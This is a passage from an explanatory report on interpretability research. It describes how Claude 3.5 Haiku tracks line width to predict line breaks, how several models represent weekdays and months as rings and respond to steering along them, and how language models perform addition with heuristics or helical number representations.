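plus terms for constants and for whatever the features miss. Each entry Tᵢⱼ is the effect of one pair of features, and it depends only on the weights. When Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to a line break, the top features were one for a current count of 35 to 50 and one for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters.

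To look for a general rule behind such pairs, the researchers trained a probe for each width from 1 to 150, to match their 150 probes for the count. They compared the two sets of probe directions before and after applying the head's matrices. In the residual stream, each count is most similar to the equal width, but the cosine similarity never exceeds about 0.25. After applying the matrices, the highest similarity is close to 1, and each count best matches a width slightly larger than itself. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

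The head therefore attends to the newline most when the count is a little below the width. Gurnee and colleagues call it a boundary head and describe its effect as "twisting" the count curve. The comparison depends on the order of the counts as much as on the size of the change. Bassi and Tomar found heads in another model that strongly rearrange representations of numerical size without keeping them in order, so those heads would be useless for a comparison.

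A simplified example shows why one matrix can work for every line width. Suppose 150 character counts are placed around a circle, 2.4 degrees apart, and the widths are placed around an identical circle. A head that rotates the counts by 8 × 2.4 = 19.2 degrees moves 42 to the position of 50, and 92 to the position of 100. The rotated count then matches the width best when eight characters remain, whatever the width is.

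With a single circle, the peak is very broad. The similarity 20 characters from the best match is still cos 48°, or 0.67. Adding two more circles, which go round two and three times over the same range and are rotated by 38.4 and 57.6 degrees, gives the code six dimensions. The similarity at that distance, averaged over the three circles, is then −0.08. Haiku's open curve fits this scheme only roughly.

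The extra circles also produce ringing, so a width far from the best match can score higher than a nearer one. This has little effect because the head uses the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores before dividing up attention. A token whose score is 6 lower than another's gets about 1/400 as much attention.

The comparison also works for other separators, such as double newlines or vertical bars. The QK circuit handles the distance, and the OV circuit separately copies the kind of separator.

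### Why one boundary head is not enough

The output of a single boundary head is not enough to tell how many characters remain in a line of text. The output depends mainly on how strongly the head attends to the newline, so its values lie close to a straight line. As the end of the line of text approaches, attention rises and then falls, which moves the output in one direction and then back. Two different distances can therefore produce the same output. For example, one of Haiku's boundary heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining.

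Haiku has three boundary heads in the same layer, each with a different offset. Their attention to the newline, plotted against the characters remaining, forms overlapping bumps, so together the heads cover the range of distances, just as the features cover the range of counts. The first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, the second head's between 10 and 20, and the third head's between 5 and 15.

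If r is the number of characters remaining, the heads together add roughly

a₁(r)·u₁ + a₂(r)·u₂ + a₃(r)·u₃

to the residual stream, where each a is one head's attention to the newline and each u is a fixed direction. Each term stays on its own line, but the terms rise and fall at different distances, so their sum follows a curve. The curve is almost flat, with 92% of the variance in two dimensions, and the distances are evenly spaced along it. After they found the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would have to be others to supply this curvature. Further sets of about three occur in other layers.

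The researchers repeated their two interventions on this two-dimensional space and found that later layers use the number of characters remaining in the line. Removing the space substantially raised the loss only where the next token was a newline. When they replaced the number of characters remaining at "called" with another number, the new number determined whether the model broke the line.

The evidence for the rotation is less direct. It comes from the head's weights and their match with where the head's attention peaks. A stronger test would be to increase the count and the width by the same amount, which should leave the prediction unchanged.

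### A similar comparison in Llama

Dunefsky and colleagues' study of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct provides causal evidence about the other side of the comparison, the target length. They gave the model prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". Partway through the model's answer, they replaced the activity at the token after the number with activity from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence. Doing this from about layer 4 to layer 18 made the model much more likely to end the sentence at the shorter length. Doing it after layer 18 had almost no effect, so something in that layer had to be carrying the target length to later tokens.

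Only three heads in layer 18 copied a noticeable amount from that token. One peaked fairly early in the sentence, another became active around the middle, and the third was strongest at the end. Their total output rose smoothly towards the target length.

In the prompts with random strings, the model had to infer the length from two strings of 30 to 50 characters before it reached a third. The marks that ended the first two strings have the same role as Haiku's newlines. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activity at these marks with activity from prompts whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length.

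For two of the three heads, each position in the string best matched a target length equal to it, but for the third, early positions matched lengths that were too long. A single offset may therefore describe some heads much better than others.

### Whether the next word fits

Whether to break a line depends on the length of the next word as well as the number of characters remaining, because "tin" would fit where "aluminum" doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activity about 90% of the way through Haiku's layers for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lay at right angles to each other and were only slightly curved.

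If both quantities instead increased along the same direction, the model would have only their sum. A case with 8 characters remaining and 10 needed would give 18, and so would one with 12 remaining and 6 needed, although only the first calls for a newline. When the directions are at right angles, the two cases are separate points on a plane, (8, 10) and (12, 6). A straight line through the points where the two numbers are equal separates the words that fit from those that don't. In a space with more dimensions, the boundary is a flat surface.

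The right angle keeps an error in one quantity from looking like a change in the other. It isn't required for such a boundary, since any two different directions would allow one.

The researchers took a flat boundary from these averages and used it to predict newlines in real text, with an AUC of 0.91. Given a random token that comes before a newline and a random one that doesn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors come from reducing the activity to three dimensions, and others occur because Haiku can't always predict the next word.

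Individual features also reflect the decision. Boundary-detecting features, about a third of the way through the model, respond to the number of characters left in the line, regardless of the next word. Later "break predictor" features are active only if the likely next token is too long to fit. One of these was the most influential feature in the aluminum graph, where it raised the probability of a newline and lowered that of "aluminum". Its two largest inputs were a boundary-detecting feature and a feature for saying "aluminum". Other features suppress the newline when the next token only just fits and, like the break predictors, they come in families.

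The flat boundary is therefore a good but incomplete summary of the decision, because it uses the length of the next token, which may be only part of a word. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) mention in *HeadVis* that Haiku's tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability". With 12 characters left on the line, "interpret" would fit but the whole word would not. Gurnee and colleagues think the model must have another mechanism for such words, but they haven't found it.

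A more thorough method would move probability to the newline from every word that is too long, not just from the most likely one. Haiku doesn't appear to do this. The method would leave the relative probabilities of the words that fit unchanged, but Haiku's predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from its predictions for the same text without newlines. Some features do make all long tokens less likely near the end of a line, which helps if the model has predicted the wrong word.

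### How the count is built

Haiku computes the count at "called", and Gurnee and colleagues found this the most complicated part of the process. The computation starts from the length of each token, which Haiku's embeddings already encode. The average embeddings for each token length from 1 to 14 characters form a rippled circle, and overlapping features respond to short, medium and long words.

An attention head can't easily add up these lengths, because its output is a weighted average, which doesn't grow with the length of the line. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way round this. For example, a head could give 5% of its attention to each token since the last newline and the rest to the newline itself. It would copy nothing from the newline, and from each other token a vector whose size is proportional to the token's length. After "element with atomic", whose tokens have 7, 5 and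 7 characters including spaces, the output would be 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 units. The output grows in proportion to the character count, but the method fails after 20 tokens, when there is no attention left to move from the newline. It also produces a straight line instead of a curve.

Haiku's heads use a rougher version. Each head attends only to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. The attention still on the newline roughly indicates how many tokens the line has. The head in effect multiplies this number by about four characters per token and adjusts for unusually long or short recent tokens.

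One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about four tokens, including the newline. Meanwhile, it adds evidence for character counts of 5 to 20 and against counts of 30 to 80, which is reasonable because three tokens rarely take up more than 30 characters. Once it stops attending to the newline, it favours a count of about 40, which corresponds to eight tokens of five characters. If the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters, it shifts towards 10 to 35. If they have five or more, it shifts the other way. In between, it blends the two estimates.

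The line in the aluminum prompt has eight tokens if every word is one token and the comma is another. At four characters per token, the estimate would be 32, ten below the true character count. But these tokens average 5.25 characters, so the correction raises the estimate.

Other heads do the same with different starting points and ranges, so together they also cover the line. In the first layer, each head's output is close to a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is curved. Heads in the second layer use this curved estimate and the token lengths to produce a sharper estimate.

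The five main heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, the typical errors would be about 11 and 7.5 characters. The analysis leaves out the MLPs, which affect the count about a quarter as much as the attention heads do.

### An illusion that disrupts the count

If the heads count from the last newline, another token that attracts their attention should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in other kinds of text, some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@". This string appears in git diffs, which record changes to computer code and where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the newline.

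The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the newline, and the model no longer reliably predicted a line break. To check whether any odd insertion would disrupt the prediction, the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most strings moderately lowered the probability of a newline from its original 0.79 but left it as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction, including ">>", "}}" and "||", mostly looked like code or separators.

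Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to have a larger effect on the newline prediction. This is a correlation, and strings that resemble code could also change the model's predictions in other ways. A second version of the illusion is harder to explain by such changes. The researchers asked Haiku which of two pieces of text was shorter, and inserting "@@" could change its answer. When the text after "@@" was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative, as expected if it counts from "@@".

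The illusion is good evidence for the account of counting because the researchers chose "@@" based on the heads' behaviour elsewhere. However, it tests where the count starts more than the shape of the curve, because a model that counted along a straight line could make the same mistake.

### How much shorter the rule is

The comparison of count and width can be described at several levels of detail. This report's author, not Gurnee and colleagues, calculated the totals below, assuming that the width, like the count, has ten features and six dimensions.

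| Description of the comparison | Directions to find first | Numbers per head | Numbers for three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every count with every width | 300 | 22,500 | 67,500 |
| Every count feature with every width feature | 20 | 100 | 300 |
| A matrix between the two six-dimensional spaces | 12 | 36 | 108 |
| One offset | 12, plus a formula for the curves | 1 | 3 |

Most of the saving comes from the features, which reduce 22,500 numbers to 100. The matrix reduces the count by less than a further factor of three. Replacing the matrix with a single offset reduces it by another factor of 36, but this works only to the extent that the curve slides along itself. The offsets that Gurnee and colleagues report are averages over many widths, so they don't show any variation between short and long lines.

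Every row also leaves out some things a full description needs, such as how sharply each head responds and what it writes to the residual stream. The scores alone don't determine the attention pattern either, because a head's attention to one token also depends on the other tokens. By Gross and colleagues' stricter measure, the offset would be a better explanation only if it also led to a useful limit on the model's errors.

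According to Gurnee and colleagues, the same computation can be described either as active features interacting through a table of weights or as an attention head rotating a curve. The feature description splits the computation into many small pieces, and the "complexity tax" is the extra difficulty this adds to understanding it.

The researchers still found features useful. Features showed them, for example, that the model represents line width only on newlines, which they hadn't expected. Features can also be found automatically, whereas the geometric description took the researchers a lot of time and required a quantity they could measure. The added complexity of a description based on features is therefore easiest to avoid when someone already suspects what the quantity is.

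The ten features can also represent some states that a single position on the curve can't. For example, two distant features can be active together, representing a count that could be near either 20 or 90. It isn't clear how much this difference matters in Haiku.

### One rule or many heuristics

The boundary heads are the strongest evidence for a parameterized rule, because the same matrix compares counts and widths across the whole range and the heads differ mainly in their offset. But the rule covers only this comparison and takes the count and the width as given. The model also needs to predict the next word, and Gurnee and colleagues explain that prediction entirely in terms of features.

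The width is the least understood of these inputs. Haiku appears to measure each earlier line with a similar counting method, using partly different attention heads. The researchers don't know whether it then uses the longest line so far, an average that favours recent lines, or some other combination. They also didn't study documents whose width changes, or special cases such as links, whose visible text is shorter than their source.

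A head that helps with line breaking may also do other things. Luger and colleagues examined one of Haiku's line-width heads on a broad range of text and found two unrelated behaviours. It connects the pieces of long words, and it connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

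The count comes from something closer to a heuristic ensemble. Each head produces a rough estimate from the number of tokens and their typical length, and the estimates add up to a fairly accurate total. The heads follow a common pattern with different settings, much like the neurons that add numbers on a circle. Yip and colleagues derived those neurons' sum from a formula and bounded its error, but no comparable derivation explains why the estimates from Haiku's heads should add up to the right count.

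Testing the model on text with unusual tokens would help show how much its heuristics depend on typical token lengths. A line of 30 one-character tokens has 30 characters, but a starting estimate of four characters per token would give 120. An exact sum of the lengths would still give 30, while rough estimates with limited corrections would probably give a higher number and lead the model to break the line too early.

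## Interventions on weekdays and months

Few researchers can experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but anyone can download a model that represents weekdays in a circle. Several groups have therefore intervened on this circle, and they disagree about whether it is continuous.

### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues (ICLR 2025) found the circles by searching through SAE features. An SAE could represent a circle with two features, but both would be active at almost every point. The penalty on active features favours covering the circle with many features, only a few of which are active at once. Neighbouring features in such a family have similar directions, so the researchers grouped features by cosine similarity, reconstructed the model's activity from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shape.

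They sorted about 25,000 features from one layer of GPT-2 into 1,000 groups, and 65,536 features from Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral, into about 2,700. To find groups that fit their definition of an irreducible feature, they scored the flat projections of each GPT-2 group on two measures:

- The separability index is how much one coordinate of a point reveals about the other, at whichever rotation it reveals least. On a circle it always reveals a lot, because each value of one coordinate leaves at most two values for the other.
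- The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits inside a narrow straight band. It is high if the group consists of features that are never active together.

An irreducible feature should score high on the first measure and low on the second. The weekdays ranked 9th of the 1,000 groups on the two measures combined, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye. In Mistral they looked through about 2,000 groups and found only the weekdays and the months. Engels and colleagues don't know why there were so few. Their clustering may miss some, or most such features may need more than two dimensions.

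A search this wide can also find circles by chance. *How to win a beer with high-dimensional statistics* (Simon, 2026) describes a bet that ten unrelated words would form a circle in word embeddings. A vocabulary of 25,000 words contains about 3 × 10³⁷ sets of ten, and a search that repeatedly replaced the worst word with a better one worked "pretty well". This objection applies much less to the weekdays, because nobody chose them for their positions and they lie in calendar order around the circle.

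Mistral's circles also contain a few points between the weekdays and between the months. "Weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lies between December and January. These positions make sense, but each belongs to its own word, so they look more like additional separate points than evidence that the rest of the gap has a meaning.

### Moving a day to another place on the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues needed models that could answer questions about weekdays and months. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions right and Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29. Mistral got 125 of 144 month questions right and Llama got 143.

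The researchers fitted a circle to the model's activations at the token for the starting day or month. They then moved the point on the circle to the position of a different day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. This left the position on the circle as the only information at that token and layer about which day or month the question was about. They made 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

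In early layers, the change shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole residual stream at that token did, so the models read the day from this plane. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

The circle from the SAE search worked nearly as well, even though the search had not used these questions. The researchers subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's score, so a negative number means that the new answer scored higher. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with a plane fitted to the questions. At layer 6, the same two planes gave −2.32 and 0.03. The SAE may therefore have found a plane that the model uses across several layers, while the direct fit may have partly reflected details of one layer.

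Engels and colleagues also moved the point to places where no day lies, using 100 angles and distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. The model's top answer depended mainly on the angle. This sweep passes through all the gaps between days, but it can't show whether points in the gaps mean anything, because the researchers recorded only which of the seven days scored highest. Recording only the top answer divides the plane into regions whether the underlying response is smooth or stepped.

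### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, recorded all the probabilities instead. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and took the activity at the last token of the prompt in layer 28 of 32. They averaged this activity over all questions with the same correct answer, which gave seven points, and fitted a smooth closed curve exactly through them.

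They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities of the seven days and of everything else. When the model answers Monday, most of the remaining probability goes to Sunday and Tuesday, so these averages also form a ring. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

d = √(½ · Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no possible answer in common.

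The researchers first compared distances between points in the model's activity with distances along the output curve. They then steered from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each step they measured how far the output was from the nearest point on the output curve, and they added up these departures over the whole path. They did the same for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages:

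| Quantity | Correlation of distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Total departure, along the curve | Total departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, steering along the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to normal than straight-line steering did. Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. With straight-line steering, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of the path, words unrelated to weekdays sometimes became more likely than any single day.

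The geometry of a circle explains much of this. If seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre. At its closest point to the centre, the nearest days (Tuesday and Wednesday) are 0.8 away and the farthest (Saturday) is 1.2 away, so the activity there barely indicates any particular day.

The comparison wasn't entirely even, however. Steering along the curve changed only 64 dimensions of the activity, while straight-line steering replaced the whole residual stream at that token with a blend of two averages. This also erased any other information about the prompt stored there, and some of the difference in the last two columns may come from that loss rather than from the shape of the path.

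A test in the other direction avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activity that would produce it, starting from the straight line. The search did not use the curve in the activity, yet the path it found bent towards that curve. The R² between the path and the curve was 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For months the figures were 0.75 and 0.32, but the researchers had added a small penalty that kept the vectors about as long as those at the ends of the path, which may have helped keep the path away from the centre.

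These experiments are good evidence that the shape of the curve matters for controlling the model's output, but they reveal less about how the model reaches its answer. The researchers grouped the activity by correct answer and chose a late layer so that the answer would already be present. As they acknowledge, all their experiments manipulate the output directly rather than a quantity the model uses to compute it.

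The meaning of a halfway point is also unclear. Halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday, the model divides its probability between two answers. That could represent a time around midnight, doubt about which day is right, or just a blend of two vectors that the model never produces by itself. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire's own account of the work, describes the activity as "seven clusters" in a circle.

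### Seven states around a ring

Gupta and colleagues tested the gaps directly. They fitted the same kind of curve to the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, but instead of arithmetic questions they used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The seven weekday names together receive 2% of the next-token probability at the end of these sentences, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions, where the high probability might itself force the model to settle on one day.

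The researchers changed the activity at the weekday token in layer 2 using the same kind of substitution as in Haiku's aluminum prompt, except that the new point could lie between two averages. As they moved this point around the ring at a constant speed, the model's output changed in seven steps, staying almost constant near each day and changing quickly between days.

Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the residual stream at layer 28, at the full stop that ends the sentence. They measured it on a grid covering the inside of the ring and some of the space outside it. Sensitivity was lowest in seven zones, one on each day, which stretched outwards from the centre like the spokes of a wheel. In earlier work, models' activity on real text tended to lie in zones of low sensitivity, so the researchers take the pattern as a sign that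 only activity on the spokes is normal.

They repeated the measurement in Mistral 7B and in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days:

| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the contrast is large along the ring but much smaller over all directions. In GPT-2 XL, it is weak even along the ring. The staircase is therefore stronger evidence than the general claim that the gaps are unusually sensitive.

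### Why late steering looks smooth

The staircase and the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues found can both be right, although they seem to conflict. After a change at layer 28, Llama has only about three layers left before it converts the activity into probabilities. A small move along the curve changes the scores of the answers roughly in proportion, even if the model never produces the in-between activity on its own. After a change at layer 2, nearly the whole network still has to run, and each layer can shrink differences near a day and enlarge differences between days.

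Each layer can have a small effect. If the contrast of 3.71 in Llama builds up evenly over the 26 layers between the change and the measurement, each layer multiplies the contrast by only about 1.05 (1.05^26 ≈ 3.6). Three layers would produce a contrast of about 1.16, which would look almost smooth.

In support of this explanation, Gupta and colleagues found that the effect of a change at layer 2 became more stepped from layer to layer. They also found the staircase when they steered the weekday token at layer 2 in the arithmetic questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used.

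In those questions, steering the weekday token gave the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but had stopped working by layer 22. Steering the last token had no effect before layer 18 and worked 83% of the time by layer 31. The early ring therefore represents the day in the question and the late ring represents the answer, so smooth steering on the late ring is weak evidence that the early one is continuous.

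### Looking for something between the days

A stepped response would matter less if the model used the gaps for something. The obvious candidate is the time of day, given the shifts Engels and colleagues found with "very early" and "very late".

Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times for each day. Early times shifted the day's position on the ring backwards and late times shifted it forwards, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring ran continuously through the week, 24 hours would take up about 51 degrees, so the largest shift would equal only about three hours.

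The model does represent the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the weekdays. To check whether the model uses the part inside or outside that plane, the researchers took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the expected hour from the model's predictions. On a continuous ring, steering halfway to the next day should change the expected hour by about 12 hours. It changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering by the same amount along the direction from "early" to "late", with its component along the ring removed, made the expected hour up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way they steered.

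The other candidate is uncertainty between two days, which would fit how probability moved in the steering experiment. The researchers wrote prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varied how strongly the wording favoured each day, and measured the model's activity at the full stop. As the wording became more balanced, the activity moved inwards along one day's spoke. At an even split it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre, but no further from the nearest spoke. In the terms used for the month detectors, the intensity fell and the angle stayed the same.

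When the wording started to favour the other day, most of the activity was on that day's spoke. An average over such prompts could fall in the gap even if no single prompt did, so the researchers looked at the two groups separately. This worked well for days two or three apart. The test was weakest for neighbouring days, where the gaps matter most, because the groups were too close to separate cleanly.

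Wurgaft and colleagues had also found that uncertainty has its own dimension. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, they grouped weekday questions by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. The model was less certain with larger numbers, and the groups formed rings arranged roughly like a cylinder. Steering around one of these rings still moved the answer through the days in order.

Gupta and colleagues then examined ordinary text to check whether the gaps between days held something they hadn't thought of. They collected 49,678 web excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, and kept 32,799 for the analysis. At first the gaps looked well filled, because the activity for each day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart.

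Most of this scatter was unrelated to the weekdays. The researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, averaged the seven versions and subtracted the average. This removes any shift that the preceding text causes in all seven days equally, but it would not remove a rotation of the ring. The spread fell to 0.23 and the points formed seven clusters, one for each day, so the context had shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

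Because every excerpt ended in the weekday, this test misses some of the phrases most likely to fill a gap between weekdays, such as "Monday night". A transformer language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so its representation at "Monday" can't depend on whether the next word is "night". The model could represent Monday night at a later token, though Gupta and colleagues found that the weekday ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size there.

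### What remains open

The researchers caution that nobody knows what causes the sensitivity zones or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activity. The scores of the weekday names explain much of the pattern, although seven peaks remained after the researchers excluded those names from the output. The sensitivity between days might also depend on the exact path of the fitted curve. Gupta and colleagues reply that this would be a problem for anyone who interprets such a curve.

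Their other main caveat is that weekdays are discrete words, so a model has more reason to treat them as separate states than it does for a quantity such as colour. The result therefore doesn't apply to Haiku's character counts.

Joshua Engels and Eric Michaud commented on a draft of the paper, as did Thomas Fel, who worked on the steering experiments. Neither group seems to have published a reply. So far, the weekday ring supports the claim that the features are arranged geometrically, and the interventions show that models use the ring's plane to determine the day. The evidence that the features are samples of a continuous curve is weak.

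### What a ring of separate points allows

As with the months, a model could still add days by rotating separate points, as long as they are roughly evenly spaced. Even spacing would put neighbouring weekdays 51.4 degrees apart, while the real gaps range from 44 to 60 degrees. Rotating by exact sevenths of a turn would miss the target by up to 8 degrees when adding one day and up to about 25 degrees when adding three or four. But the rotated point would always be nearest to the right day, whatever the order of gaps in this range. The zones of low sensitivity might also help, since a small miss would have little effect on later layers.

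Training experiments also suggest that the placement of the points matters. Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, added a training penalty that pulled the representation of each item towards its own point on a chosen curve. The penalty set no targets for the stretches between these points. Placing numbers on a helix raised a small model's accuracy on unseen additions, averaged over training, from 18% to 70%. The method helped most when the curve was regular and suited the computation.

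## Interventions on arithmetic

Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8, so whether it calculates with a curve depends on how it adds numbers. Many of the neurons involved in arithmetic are narrow. For example, one is active when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another when the first number is even. In late 2024, one group of researchers described such neurons as a collection of separate rules, and a few months later another group described them as parts of a small number of waves.

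### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general method or from memory. They gave four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model matter for arithmetic, they replaced one part's activity at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

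A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. When the researchers set everything outside these parts to its average activity, faithfulness was 0.96. A faithfulness of 1 means that the correct answer scores as well as in the intact model, and 0 means that it scores no better than if every part were at its average. Within the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness.

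The researchers then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore raises the score of the correct answer, 158, along with those of about thirty wrong ones. Other neurons respond when one of the two numbers falls in a certain range or has a certain remainder after division. A neuron counted as a heuristic if the problems that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the problems that fit such a pattern. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% qualified.

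When the researchers removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit that type's pattern fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. For each problem, they also removed neurons of several types that fit it, which hurt accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons of types that didn't. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers.

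The removals show that these neurons matter and that their patterns predict where they matter, but not that the patterns are unrelated. Suppose a neuron follows a wave that peaks at results of 2, 7, 12 and so on. Its activity is 1 at those results, 0.31 at the numbers on either side and −0.81 at the rest. If negative values become zero, the neuron looks like a detector for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. With the same change, a slow wave looks like a detector for a range. Nikankin and colleagues knew of earlier work on waves, but argued that the waves were only part of a more complex mechanism. They also acknowledged that people had chosen the categories.

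### A helix of numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent the numbers themselves. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the vectors for the numbers vary strongly with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and they also drift steadily in one direction. The researchers therefore described the activity at the token for a number a as a fixed matrix multiplied by the list

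a, cos(360°·a/T), sin(360°·a/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With one period, this formula gives an ordinary helix, a circle combined with a steady rise. With four periods, the helix has four circles and needs nine numbers.

To test the formula, they took the activity at the first number in one problem, replaced it with the formula's version of a different number, and measured how much the score of the new answer rose. These are the results for GPT-J at the best layer for each description:

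| Replacement | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The real activity for the new number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the steady rise | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

Principal components capture the most variance possible, so the helix's better result suggests that it captures the activity that matters for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect. The helix did worse than the principal components on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the model probably also represents numbers in ways that the formula leaves out.

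Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add with the clock algorithm known from small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs read the answer from it. GPT-J needed only 1% of its neurons to answer 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

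They could not find out how the MLPs combine two angles into one. They suspected that the model uses the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B,

but were unable to isolate this calculation. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design. The evidence for waves in the inputs and outputs of addition was therefore stronger than the evidence for the clock algorithm between them.

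### Approximate size and last digit

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. On one path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

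The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't mention addition, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where the model has to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so the year of volume 36 ends in 5, the last digit of 6 + 9 = 15. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18.

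The researchers described the last-digit features as a lookup table. A complete table would have 100 entries, but like the table for months, it would reduce to a rotation if every entry followed the same pattern. The circle would have a period of 10, so each unit would correspond to a turn of 36 degrees. Slow waves could similarly provide the approximate size. The graph does not show whether Haiku's features are samples of such waves.

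### How Llama gets from August to February

Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to individual neurons, using questions about months, weekdays and times on a 24-hour clock, as well as sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. The model's errors alone are hard to reconcile with a rotation. With the months numbered 1 to 12, the model was always right when the starting month and the offset added up to 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when they added up to more. With a rotation, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January.

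The researchers used distributed alignment search to locate the calculation. This method looks for a small set of directions that hold one variable. It copies the activity in those directions from one prompt to another and adjusts the directions until the output changes as it should. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, copying worked for 93% of new prompt pairs for the starting month and 98% for the offset. After that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while copying the answer worked for 85% of pairs. The results for weekdays and hours were similar, which suggested a shared calculation in this MLP.

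The researchers then copied activity between tasks. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Across all sums up to 24, the model gave the expected month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. When activity was copied from a month question into a plain sum, the model answered with the month question's total more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. It never answered with a month.

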